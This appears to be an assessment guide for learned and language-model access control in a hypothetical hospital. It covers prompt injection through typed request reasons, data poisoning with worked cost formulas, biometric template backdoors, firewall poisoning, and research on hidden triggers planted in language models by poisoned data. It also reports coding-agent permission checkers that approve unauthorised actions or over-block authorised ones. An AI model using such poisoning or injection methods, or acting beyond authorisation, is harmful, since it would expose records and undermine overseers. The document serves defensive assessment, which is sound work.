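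Researchers went on to study some of these limits. An updated version of *Machine Learning in Access Control*, which covers work to the end of 2024, reports a follow-up study in which minor changes to the inputs did lead to wrong decisions, although constraints specific to access control reduced the problem somewhat. Other researchers added data about the user's surroundings, or worked on removing chosen data from a trained model without fully retraining it. According to *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), none of the models that made the decisions in this research was a large language model. The paper proposes using agents built on language models for the next step.

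### Risk scores and hand-written limits

A designer can also keep the written rules and use a model only to supply a risk score. The updated survey describes a hospital prototype by Srivastava and colleagues that assessed requests by time, location, frequency and the sensitivity of the record. Frequency is itself a write path, because a clerk can change it by making more requests. The written rules determine how the score affects a decision, so the assessor has to examine them as closely as the model.

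Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found in October 2026 that it is easy to make mistakes in the ordinary written rules that set a fixed outer limit on what a system can grant. They studied systems in which a small program refuses every request on a list of forbidden cases, whatever the learned component proposes. Somebody has to write that list, usually by reading the organisation's policy and turning its prohibitions into rules that a program can apply.

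To test this, the researchers removed the formal rules from five public policies and gave the remaining prose to one member of the research team and three language models. Each turned the sentences that sounded like prohibitions into refusal rules. A program then checked every refusal rule against every possible request and rejected any rule that would refuse something the real policy allows. The largest policy had 794,250 possible requests.

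Between 50 and 70 per cent of the rules based on explicit restrictions failed the check, depending on the writer. This was usually because the original sentence held only within its own section. In one policy, for example, only the sales department may send, view or search invoices, but a separate rule lets auditors read them. Without the check, the four writers' lists would have refused between 16 and 78 per cent of everything the policies allow. Twelve of the 113 rules written by the language models had the opposite fault. They passed the check but protected nothing, because they matched no possible request.

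These rates may not apply to a hospital's own staff. Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, and the only human writer was an author who had already seen the results of the check. The faulty rules also denied too much access, which might delay treatment but would not expose a record. Still, an administrator with full authority to edit the outer limit may not know what an edit will do.

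Checking every possible request is fast when a program can list them all. A laptop from 2014 took less than a second to check a policy with 600,000 possible requests. Random testing is a poor substitute, because a random sample of 1,000 requests would have about a 50% chance of missing a rule that wrongly refuses 400 of them.

The same study found a failure that does expose records. Using a policy they had invented, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed some attributes from requests before they reached the outer limit. The outer limit then missed about 60 per cent of the requests it should have refused. The learned component happened to refuse most of those, so the system granted only about 3 per cent, but a component that granted everything would have let the full 60 per cent through. The exact figures depend on the invented policy and on how much data was removed. Someone assessing a real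 system can more simply check what each written rule does when a field is empty.

### Language models and text that acts as an instruction

Operators can give a language model its policy in two ways. *LLMAC* (2026) trains the model on generated examples of requests and correct decisions, so the policy ends up in the weights. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and puts the policy in the prompt. In that study, phone users wrote short statements of their privacy preferences, and a model used these to decide whether apps could access the camera, location and other resources. On a dataset of 307 statements and 14,682 user decisions, the model agreed with the majority of users in up to 86 per cent of cases. In this design, anyone who can edit the statement can change the policy.

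Accuracy may no longer be the main obstacle. Jing and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, with its weights fixed throughout. It judged all 160 of their test requests correctly, and 99.1 per cent of another 1,215 drawn from public examples of written policies. But a language model with fixed weights still has other write paths that can change its decisions.

An ordinary program keeps its rules apart from its data. If Bob types a sentence into a box marked "reason for access", the program may store or ignore it, but the sentence cannot become an entry in the access list. A language model receives the policy, the facts and Bob's sentence as one stretch of text, and it has no reliable way to separate instructions from material it should only assess. It may therefore treat part of Bob's sentence as an instruction and apply the policy differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place the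 weights and the system prompt inside the trusted computing base and user input outside it. They advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

The strict test does not detect this problem. If the model keeps no memory, it gives the same answers after any two histories, so it passes. Bob influences the decision through the wording of his current request. NIST's phrase "compromising the functioning" of a mechanism does seem to cover this case, since he would be changing how the mechanism works without altering any stored code or data.

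The assessor therefore needs another test, which keeps the user, record, action and context the same and varies only the free text. The decisions should be the same unless the written policy allows the text to affect them, as it might for a declared emergency. As with the strict test, passing requires an argument from the design, for instance that free text never reaches the model. If the system saves the text in a memory or retrieval store, the text may also affect other people's requests, and the strict test is relevant again.

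Published accuracy figures may not account for this path. Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps do not plant instructions or falsify their own descriptions, and treated detecting such behaviour as a separate problem. Their figure of 86 per cent accuracy therefore applies only when nobody is trying to manipulate the model.

### The hospital's completed list

To fill every row, suppose the hospital also rents a language model to judge emergency requests. Staff type a reason for each request, and the system adds passages from a store of ward guidance before the model decides. The model keeps no memory between requests.

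Training records, labels and typed reasons have no protection. Almost any staff member can write to them during ordinary work, even without authority to change decisions, so the assessor should test these paths first. The ward and shift entries are easier to overlook. Personnel officers are allowed to move staff between wards but may not realise that each move changes who can read which records.

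| Write path | Who can write | Authority to change decisions | Protection | How a change would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Two software engineers | Yes, with an administrator's approval | Signed releases | Checksum differs from the approved copy |
| Stored weights | Nightly training program; storage staff | Training program: schedule approved, effects unspecified. Storage staff: none | File permissions | Replay set; the checksum changes every night anyway |
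| Training records | Everyone who requests a record | None | None | Replay set, if it includes the affected requests |
| Labels | Anyone who complains or stays silent | None | None | Staff review a sample of uncomplained-of grants |
| Ward and shift of each user | Personnel officers; rota clerks | Yes, for genuine moves | Login to each system | Change log, compared with actual postings |
| Threshold of 0.35 | Administrators | Yes | A second administrator must approve | Settings log; replay set |
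| Prompt, reply format and sampling settings | Administrators | Yes | A second administrator must approve | Settings log; repeated runs of stored emergency requests |
| Store of ward guidance | Ward managers | To publish guidance only | Login | List of new and edited documents |
| Typed reason for an emergency | Anyone who makes an emergency request | To explain the request only | None | Paired requests that differ only in wording |
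| Supplier's language model | The supplier | Only as the contract allows | Fixed version; notice of updates | Version number; stored emergency requests |
| Weights in working memory | Hardware faults; programs that share the processor | None | Error-correcting memory | Error log; replay set on the live machine |

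## Measuring how far users can shift decisions through training data

Bob unintentionally changed Carl's access through the hospital's training records. Doing this deliberately is poisoning the mechanism, and an attacker may need only an ordinary account and some time.

Nearly every mechanism that learns from its users' requests can be poisoned to some degree, so the assessor has to find out how far a given number of requests can shift its decisions. For a very simple learner, this can be worked out with a little algebra, which also shows what to look for in a real system.

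### The cost of moving a centre

Suppose a detector describes each request by one number, such as how many records the user has opened in the past hour. The detector calculates the average of this number over the n requests it has accepted so far, and this average is called the centre. It accepts a new request if the request's number is within r of the centre, then updates the average to include it.

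An attacker wants the detector to accept a request that lies 3r from the centre, so the centre has to move by 2r. For now, assume that only the attacker's requests arrive. The detector refuses any point beyond its edge, and a point well inside the edge moves the centre less, so the worst case is a series of points that each lie exactly on the current edge. The first moves the centre by r/(n+1), the second by r/(n+2), and so on. After m points,

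shift = r/(n+1) + r/(n+2) + … + r/(n+m) ≈ r ln((n+m)/n)

With n = 1,000, a shift of r takes about 1,700 points, a shift of 2r about 6,400, and a shift of 3r about 19,000. The number rises steeply because the model never discards old points.

That is also why operators may not want such a detector. After a few years, it would hardly respond to a real change in how people work. A common alternative gives each new point a fixed weight, say 1/1,000:

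new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre)/1,000

Every point at the edge now moves the centre by r/1,000, however many came before. A shift of 2r takes 2,000 points and a shift of 3r takes 3,000. The detector adapts faster to both honest users and attackers.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved both results for data with any number of dimensions. Their bound for a detector that keeps all past data is again r ln(1 + m/n), and they credit Nelson and Joseph with first showing that the attacker's effort grows exponentially. With a fixed weight, the shift is exactly rm/n. The shift also grows linearly on average if the detector stores a fixed number of points and replaces the oldest one, or a random one, whenever a new point arrives. In simulations, the attack still advanced linearly when the detector replaced the stored point nearest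 to the new one, even though this rule keeps the stored points varied, and it advanced faster in data with more dimensions.

These results assume that r stays fixed and that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre but can only add points. Assuming this much knowledge is standard in security, and it is reasonable for the hospital because staff can see which requests succeed.

### What normal traffic does to the attack

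In practice other people's requests arrive too, and they pull the centre back. Let v be the attacker's share of the updates, and let the normal requests average out at the original centre, which we can call zero. If the centre has moved to c, an attacker's point pushes it forward by r/n and a normal point pulls it back by c/n on average, where 1/n is the fixed weight. The average change per update is

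(v·r − (1−v)·c)/n

The attacker's updates and the legitimate ones balance when the centre has moved a distance c = r·v/(1−v), where v is the attacker's share of the updates. An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the updates can hold the centre at about 0.05r, and one who supplies half can hold it at r. If each update has a weight of 1/1,000 and the attacker supplies 5 per cent of them, the centre covers 95 per cent of the distance to that point in about 3,200 updates, and continuing the attack moves it little further.

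Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the same limit, but it assumes that the detector accepts every normal request, wherever the centre is. They themselves call this assumption artificial. If all the normal requests were exactly at zero, it would hold until the centre passed r. The detector would then refuse all of them, so they would no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker would again move it by r/1,000 with every point.

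Normal requests are more likely to be spread out, in which case the detector starts refusing some of them earlier. If they lie evenly between −r and r, it begins to refuse the leftmost points as soon as the centre moves to the right. These points pull back hardest, so the average pull falls from c to c(2r−c)/(4r), which is never more than r/4. An attacker who sends 5 per cent of the requests can now hold the centre at 0.11r, about twice the earlier figure, and one who sends more than 20 per cent can push it as far as they like. An assessor who relied on the simpler formula would have expected a 20 per cent share to move the centre by only 0.25r.

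Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch how many normal requests the detector refuses. If the proportion exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe copy and switches learning off for a while. The attacker can then move the centre by at most

r·(v + α(1−v)) / ((1−v)(1−α))

For a share of 5 per cent and a limit of 0.5 per cent, this comes to about 0.06r. The operator needs a set of requests known to be normal and must tolerate wrong refusals up to the limit. At the hospital, with 1,000,000 requests a day, a limit of 0.5 per cent would allow about 5,000 wrong refusals a day before the alarm went off.

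Tests of the theory used recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the detector's edge, so by the formula an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to get one accepted. For the attack requiring 15.2 per cent, a simulation failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16 per cent. The formula is therefore accurate, but the example of a 2r shift overstated the difficulty of these attacks.

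The 5 per cent is a share of the requests that are averaged together, so a clerk needs fewer requests to reach it when the group is smaller. No clerk could send the 50,000 requests a day needed across the whole hospital. But if the hospital kept a separate centre for each ward, and one ward produced 200 requests a day, a clerk could reach 5 per cent of that ward's updates with 11 requests.

### When the attacker supplies every update

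The limit disappears as v approaches 100 per cent. This can happen when a system keeps a separate model for each person, as face recognition does. Anderson's reference monitor relies on the system identifying users correctly, so an attack on identification bypasses the access check without tampering with it.

A face recognition system stores a template, a set of measurements of the user's face. A face looks different with age, beards and lighting, so some systems add a new sample to the template whenever they accept one. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studies an attacker who can stand in front of the camera and has one photograph of the victim, but cannot open the stored template. The attacker wears specially coloured glasses that make the system's measurements fall between those of their own face and the victim's. Each accepted sample moves the template a little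 toward the attacker's face, until the system accepts the attacker without the glasses.

The researchers simulated this on photographs of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, using three recognition networks and templates that began with ten samples. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised photographs. The ranges below cover the results for the three networks.

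| How the system compares a new face | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the average, counting recent samples more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| With the nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With the nearest, counting recent samples more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |

The first two rows agree with the algebra. A template of ten samples is easy to shift, and giving recent samples extra weight makes it easier still. Comparing with the nearest sample is much worse, because a single planted sample can let the attacker in regardless of how many honest ones surround it. These figures are for an attacker who knows which network the system uses. When the attacker had to prepare the glasses on a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5 and 30 per cent.

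The victim would probably not have noticed the attack. The template kept all its old samples, so the system still accepted its owner and wrong refusals hardly rose. In earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, where the system discarded old samples, wrong refusals passed 40 per cent after five injections. The small rise here would not have triggered Kloft and Laskov's alarm, which also needs a reserve of known-good samples that a phone or door lock does not have.

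Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a different detector, which compares the directions of successive template updates. Poisoned samples all pull the template towards the attacker's face, while honest ones tend to move it in varying directions. The detector caught over 99 per cent of attacks by the second injection. When the threshold was set so that both kinds of error were equally common, it wrongly flagged 5 to 8 per cent of honest updates, depending on the network, and 11 to 15 per cent when the user was wearing glasses. Losing an update does not block a login, but if the template keeps missing changes in the user's appearance, the system may start to refuse that user later. The study did not measure how often this happens.

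### Rules that a few records can change

Access rules often resemble the nearest-sample comparison more than the average. Web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a web application, are a good example. Most of them look for known attacks. *WAPP* (2026), a study from the Cairo security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, describes one that instead learns from live traffic what legitimate values look like in each form field and blocks everything else.

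With its defences off, the system learned a rule for a username field from 990 clean records, and the rule blocked all ten test attacks. The researchers then added poisoned records that the existing firewall had let through. When these made up 0.2 per cent of the training data, or about two records, the new rule admitted 17 per cent of the attacks on average. At 0.5 per cent, or about five records, it admitted half, and at 1 per cent or more it admitted all of them. In a pilot run on a similar field, the rule never refused a legitimate value, even when it admitted every attack.

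A share of 0.5 per cent would barely have moved Kloft and Laskov's centre. The difference probably arises because a list of permitted characters is not an average. Once a character counts as normal, the rule permits it, even if 990 honest usernames don't contain it. An assessor should find out early whether a learned component averages its examples or whether a few of them can make it more permissive.

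The defence in *WAPP* combines seven signals. It ignores requests that failed or that the existing firewall flagged, and it writes no rule for a page until enough requests have arrived from enough network addresses over at least 12 hours. It can also cap the number of records from one address, though this made no difference in the tests. The most useful signal was a frequency floor, which permits a special character only if at least 90 per cent of the values in that field contain it.

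On a fixed set of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, eight of the eleven rules learned without the defence admitted at least one attack. With all seven of the defence's signals on, one rule in nine did, and the share of attacks admitted fell from 35 to 9 per cent. A resilience score combining these two measures rose from 53 to 90 per cent. Kruegel and Vigna's older method of profiling web requests scored 62 per cent on the same data.

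The defence wrongly refused about 2 per cent of legitimate requests in that experiment, but the test requests contained little punctuation. It refused 12 of 15 legitimate values on the username field and every legitimate value on a free-text comment field. For example, it refuses "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few comments contain a comma or an exclamation mark.

Lowering the floor helps honest users but also reduces the number of records that an attacker has to plant. In a larger test of the username field, a 90 per cent floor rejected 28 of 43 legitimate names, while a 10 per cent floor rejected none and still blocked all 13 genuine attacks. In another experiment, an attacker who used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours got a forbidden character into as many as half of the values. The 90 per cent floor stopped this attack, but a 10 per cent floor would not have excluded that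 character.

### Requiring a second source

Counting requests is a weak way to decide whether to trust them, since an attacker can send more. A learner can instead use evidence that the attacker does not control. Lin, Cheng and Mao (2026), in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization*, tried this on a problem close to the hospital's. Some web applications check that a user has logged in but not whether that user may open the requested record, so any logged-in user can read someone else's file by changing the record number in a request. The researchers built a monitor that sits in front of such an application and must infer from the traffic who may do what to which record, without access to the real permissions.

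The obvious way to learn is to treat a successful request as a permitted one. If the application is faulty, this teaches the monitor to permit whatever the fault allows. Lin and colleagues list five ways in which false evidence can build up:

- A request succeeds, and the monitor takes the success as proof that the request was allowed.
- One event produces several observations, and the monitor counts them as separate confirmations.
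- A record appears in public search results, and the monitor concludes that a particular user may open it.
- Successful requests introduce records that no other evidence connects to the user.
- Old evidence goes on counting after someone has withdrawn the permission.

The first is almost exactly the hospital's rule of learning from grants that drew no complaint.

The monitor has two main defences. It quarantines a successful request, which means it doesn't use the request as evidence until other evidence supports it. It also confirms a permission only when two independent sources agree, such as the record of someone assigning the file to the user and the user's own list of files. The researchers tested the monitor on 64,400 simulated requests to an application that never refused anything, and it confirmed none of the permissions that users should not have had. When either defence was removed,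 it confirmed all of them. Two simpler learners also confirmed all of them.

That result shows that both defences are needed against users who can only send requests. Attackers in the simulation had no way to forge the second source, so the result is weak evidence about users who can also get a false entry into, say, the ward rota.

The monitor raised an alert on 34 per cent of legitimate requests and sent 44 per cent of all requests for human review. It always raised an alert when a legitimate user had only one fresh, independent source of evidence, and never when the user had two. In the tested configuration, requests under review still went through, so no legitimate user was refused, but most of the attacks went through as well. The monitor blocked only the requests made after someone had explicitly withdrawn a permission, which were about a tenth of the unauthorised ones. At the same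 review rate, a hospital with a million requests a day would need people to check 440,000 of them. If it refused those requests instead, a third of its legitimate users' requests might fail.

Accepting a single source cut the false alerts to 15 per cent, and the monitor still confirmed no false permissions. Lin and colleagues rightly warn that this does not prove one source is enough, since their simulated attackers never forged a source.

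### Why screening the data is not enough

All these defences inspect training records and keep out the suspicious ones. Bob's four requests would have passed because his shift and ward matched the rota. A deliberate attacker could do the same using only accurate records, by choosing which of their real duties to do often.

Screening can also fail because the effect of a record depends on the other records in the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this with language models in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 training examples contained numbers and no German. A second copy of the original model, trained on these examples alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean examples, which the original model had written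 for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

A screener would have found nothing wrong by reading the 5,000 examples or by training a test model on them, because the harmless data activated the effect.

Three other experiments found the same pattern:

| What the poisoned data taught | Poisoned data alone | With clean data mixed in |
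|---|---|---|
| Answering as if in the 19th century, from outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful answers, from examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading marked digits as 7, in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The increase in harmful answers is the smallest, and the untrained model already gave them 4.3 per cent of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) always appears together with a marker (the name Michael). Training could attribute the new behaviour to either, and it mostly attributes it to the task, which is the larger feature, so nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour. That rules the task out and leaves the marker. In their formula, the strength of the hidden effect is

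1 / (1 + B/p + B/(A + q·k))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the two kinds match. A and B are constants that describe how strongly training resists a change. With the values chosen for illustration (A = 50, B = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

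This is the opposite of the result for the centre, where more normal traffic always weakened the attack. The formula r·v/(1−v) holds for a model that can only move one average. A flexible model can learn a separate response to a rare marker, and ordinary traffic may help it do this. Clarke and colleagues also cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean data. A low percentage of poisoned data therefore doesn't show that models like these are safe.

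Nobody has shown the effect in an access control system. The language models were small, the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, and the German experiment needed at least 500 poisoned examples. Clean data on unrelated subjects did not produce the effect in that experiment. Hospital logs might, however, because they hold many records of the same kind that differ in a few fields.

One possible defence is to remove or standardise features that identify where a record came from, so the model has no marker to learn. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, but they have not tested this against an attacker who picks a different marker. The hospital could drop fields that its model doesn't need, but it would have to keep the ward and the shift. The model would lose little accuracy if the dropped fields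 were irrelevant. Otherwise it would wrongly refuse some staff, and the hospital would have to test it on real requests to find out how many.

### A test and a pass mark for the hospital

The effect of a record depends on everything else in the training data, so the assessor has to test the trained model as well as the records. In the test below, the assessor plants requests in a copy of the system and measures what they change.

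1. **Set a budget.** The assessor looks in the logs for the largest number of requests that one account makes in a day without anyone querying it. Suppose this is 200. Five colluding members of staff could then send 1,000.
2. **Choose targets.** The assessor draws 300 requests at random from those that the written policy requires the system to refuse, and adds requests for the most sensitive records.
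3. **Plant the requests.** On an isolated copy, the assessor mixes planted requests into thirty days of real logs and runs the nightly training with every defence switched on. Whoever designs the planted requests should know the training rule. They should include honest-looking requests like Bob's, and start with one a day before working up to the full budget. The copy has to decide each request afresh, because the hospital trains only on requests that it granted.
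4. **Run a control.** A second copy trains on the same thirty days, with the same random numbers but no planted requests. Anything that would have changed without an attacker changes in both copies.
5. **Compare.** After each night, the assessor runs the targets and the replay set through both copies. This is the relaxed test, with the planted requests as the only difference between the two histories.

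*WAPP* offers a useful precedent for the pass mark, because it requires a rule to meet one limit on poisoning and another on wrong refusals. Its specific limits would not suit a hospital, though. It allows up to 5 per cent wrong refusals, which would be about 50,000 a day. Its poisoning score, which must not exceed 0.10, is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks admitted and the share of rules that admit any. If one rule out of twenty were faulty and admitted every test attack, the score would be 0.095 and the policy would pass.

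The hospital should keep its measures separate:

| Measure, at the full budget | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Targets that the control refuses and the poisoned copy grants | None |
| Requests for sensitive records that change from refuse to grant | None, with an argument from the design |
| Other decisions in the replay set that differ from the control | At most 0.1% |
| Legitimate requests that the defences cause the system to refuse | At most 0.1%, or about 1,000 a day |

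The last row needs a separate comparison, using clean logs, between a copy with the defences on and one with them off. Without this comparison, an operator could pass the other three rows by refusing nearly every request. The 0.1 per cent figures are judgements, and a hospital with few staff to handle wrongly refused requests may need a lower figure.

If none of the 300 random targets opens, the assessor can be about 95 per cent confident that the planted requests would open fewer than 1 per cent of such targets. If the hospital receives 10,000 requests a day that it should refuse, it could still grant up to 100 of them, and a cleverer attacker might find more. Sensitive records therefore also need an argument based on the system's design.

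The hospital's small model fails because four planted requests that look like Bob's, out of a budget of 1,000, are enough to make it grant Carl's request. Moving each weight by a hundredth of the gap instead of a tenth makes the model learn ten times more slowly, but this raises the number only to 35, which one account could easily submit in a day.

Limiting the weight w₂ helps. A night-shift request for a record on another ward scores exactly w₂, and the threshold is 0.35. If the training program can never raise w₂ above 0.34, the system will refuse every such request, however many users make. The assessor can check this by reading one line of code and confirming that nothing else can write to the weight. Bob and Carl would still have access to patients on their own ward, and the limit would wrongly refuse only night staff with a legitimate reason to open a record on another ward.

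## Measuring drift that nobody intended

Even with w₂ capped, the model's other decisions can become wrong as the hospital changes. This drift can occur without an attacker and continue for months before anyone notices.

### How decisions go wrong without an attacker

Suppose the hospital merges two wards, and many nurses start asking for records from a ward the system doesn't list as theirs. The model still gives the same answer to any given request, but the mix of requests has changed, which statisticians call covariate drift. If the model gets 5 per cent of cross-ward requests wrong and 0.1 per cent of all others, and cross-ward requests rise from 1 to 10 per cent of the total, its mistakes rise from about 1,500 a day to 5,900.

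An overall accuracy score may not reveal drift. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector with a threshold meant to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless programs. In two later months, it flagged 0.35 and 0.62 per cent of them. Meanwhile, a standard measure of how well the detector ranked malicious programs above harmless ones never fell below 0.9986 out of 1.

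A new privacy rule causes a different problem, called concept drift. Suppose all ward staff could read psychiatric notes until March, but only the treating team may read them afterwards. The requests and the model's weights can stay the same, but the right answer has changed. Moving the threshold is a poor remedy because it changes how many requests the model refuses without teaching it which ones to refuse. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a study of attack detection in an industrial test plant, found that recalibration brought false alarms back under control, but it still recommended retraining where the plant's configuration had changed.

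Retraining doesn't always solve the problem. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a fraud-detection experiment in which an unchanged model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Retrained models scored 6 to 10 per cent higher than the unchanged one, but their scores also fell.

Retraining can also make a model lose a rare exception. Nobi and colleagues warned that fine-tuning an access control network risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what the network learned earlier. This can happen in the hospital's small model. Suppose it has a third feature, x₃, which is 1 for the on-call anaesthetist and has weight w₃ = 0.1. The policy lets the anaesthetist open records on any ward at night, and the approved model grants these requests with a score of w₂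 + w₃ = 0.4.

Twenty day-shift staff now open records on their own wards, which raises w₁ from 0.5 to 0.94. Three night-shift staff then do the same on theirs. Their requests score above 1, so the training program lowers both weights, and w₂ falls from 0.3 to 0.242. (Bob's requests raised w₂ because w₁ was still low.) The anaesthetist's next request scores 0.342, below the threshold of 0.35, so the model refuses it, even though none of the 23 requests that changed the weights came from an anaesthetist.

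### Two feedback loops

A model trained on past grants treats excess permissions as correct. Most organisations have some, because permissions accumulate as people change jobs. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) points out that logs record these permissions as the ground truth, even where they differ from the policy managers intended.

Suppose the hospital starts with 1,000 excess permissions. Each night's training extends them to similar users, as it did from Bob to Carl, and increases the number by 10 per cent. Reviewers then find and remove 5 per cent. This leaves 1,000 × 1.1 × 0.95 = 1,045 after one night and about 3,700 after thirty. The number would fall only if reviewers removed more than one in eleven every night. These rates are invented, but the same comparison between spread and removal applies to any system that learns from its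 own grants. The assessor has to measure accuracy against the written policy rather than the logs, because the model will agree more closely with the logs as the errors spread.

The other loop starts with refusals. The hospital trains only on requests it granted, so the anaesthetist's refused request produces no training example. The anaesthetist's own requests therefore can't restore the weight w₃, and the refusals continue unless other people's requests happen to raise w₂ again.

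As *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge grants bail, and lenders see repayments only on loans they made. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have tried to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved from the applicants they accepted. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested this method in 2004 and found that it worked only under narrow conditions.

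A hospital can check whether a refusal was correct more easily than a lender can, because a reviewer can usually compare the refused request with the written policy and the staff rota without granting it. Checking a random sample of refusals every week would supply the missing evidence. Complaints are a weaker source because a refused nurse may ask a colleague to open the record instead of complaining.

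### Whether drift is tampering

The hospital could argue that drift is a correctness fault, not tampering, because NIST's definition of tampering requires intent and nobody acted to change a decision. Software has always gone out of date when its surroundings changed, and engineers treat updating it as maintenance.

An assessor could argue that the mechanism now running is not the one that was approved, so the certificate no longer applies, even if nobody intended the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an AI agent's track record applies only to the model version and prompts under which it was collected.

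The hospital is right about the merged wards and the privacy rule, because in both cases the approved weights are still in place and the same request in the same context gets the same answer as before. The assessor is right about the anaesthetist, whose request the approved weights granted and the new weights refuse. Other people's requests caused that change and nobody specified it, so it meets the definition of tampering for a mechanism that learns.

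Work on authorising AI agents also looks at effects. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that a change is neither automatically relevant to authorisation nor exempt from review because it came from the agent's own learning. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) adds that a change in the agent's surroundings can make a permission out of date even if the agent is the same. The assessor therefore has to look for changes in both the agent and its surroundings, which need different remedies. Restoring the approved weights would give the anaesthetist access again but would do nothing about the privacy rule.

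### The replay comparison

To find out what retraining changed, the assessor runs the same stored requests through the old and new versions.

1. **Store the requests.** Each one needs its full context as it stood at the time. Otherwise a nurse who has since moved wards will look like a changed decision. A checksum of the replay set shows that nobody has altered it between comparisons.
2. **Run the approved version twice.** If the model involves chance, some answers will differ between the two runs, and the assessor needs to know how many.
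3. **Run the new version.** Missing and unreadable answers need a separate count, because a system that treats them as refusals will appear stricter than it is.
4. **Sort the changed decisions.** The assessor counts new grants and new refusals separately.
5. **Review the new grants first, against the written policy.** A wrong grant exposes a record, which nobody can reverse, and the person who benefits is unlikely to report it. New refusals come next, starting with any that could delay treatment.

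Suppose the hospital's replay set holds 10,000 requests, of which the approved model refuses 100:

| | New model grants | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved model grants** | 9,894 | 6 |
| **Approved model refuses** | 4 | 96 |

Ten decisions changed, or 0.1 per cent, which just meets the bound used earlier. The new model grants 4 per cent of the requests that the approved model refused, although it looks slightly stricter overall because total grants fell from 9,900 to 9,898. If the hospital refuses 10,000 requests a day, that would mean about 400 new grants a day. With only 100 refusals in the sample, the true daily figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 1,000. The replay set should therefore contain far more refusals than ordinary traffic does.

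McNemar's exact test, a common test for paired decisions, checks whether decisions changed in one direction more often than expected if both directions were equally likely. For four new grants and six new refusals, it gives p = 0.75, which is no sign of a shift in either direction. Any of the four new grants may still be a serious breach. The result would be equally reassuring if 400 decisions had changed each way.

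The comparison detects only changes in the model. To detect a change in who asks for what, the assessor also has to run the approved model on a fresh sample of requests and check its answers. To detect a change in which answers are right, the assessor compares the stored answers with the current policy. Written rules are easier to compare because tools such as Margrave, cited by Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, can analyse how an edit to a policy changes its decisions without relying on a sample.

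### How much recent updates changed

The closest published comparison to the hospital's involves coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Some use a separate model, called a permission checker, to approve or block the agent's actions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the requests that three such checkers received and resent them unchanged to the usual model and to a stronger one from the same company. The table shows how many actions outside the user's authorisation each model approved.

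| Product | Usual model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Codex | 77 of 84 | 82 of 84 |
| Qwen Code | 25 of 35 | 26 of 35 |

The improvement in Claude Code is misleading because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the checker's second stage, and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134. Chance also had a large effect. The usual model wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so an assessor who ran each version once could have mistaken random variation for the effect of an update.

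Writing down the missing rules helped much more than changing the model. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had gathered. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of what the user permitted, the share of wrong approvals fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, depending on the product. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so rules written by ordinary users might help less.

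Adding a component can change as many decisions as replacing one. Jing and colleagues placed a second reviewing model after their most accurate one. It removed the only wrong approval among 1,215 requests but also vetoed 171 lawful ones.

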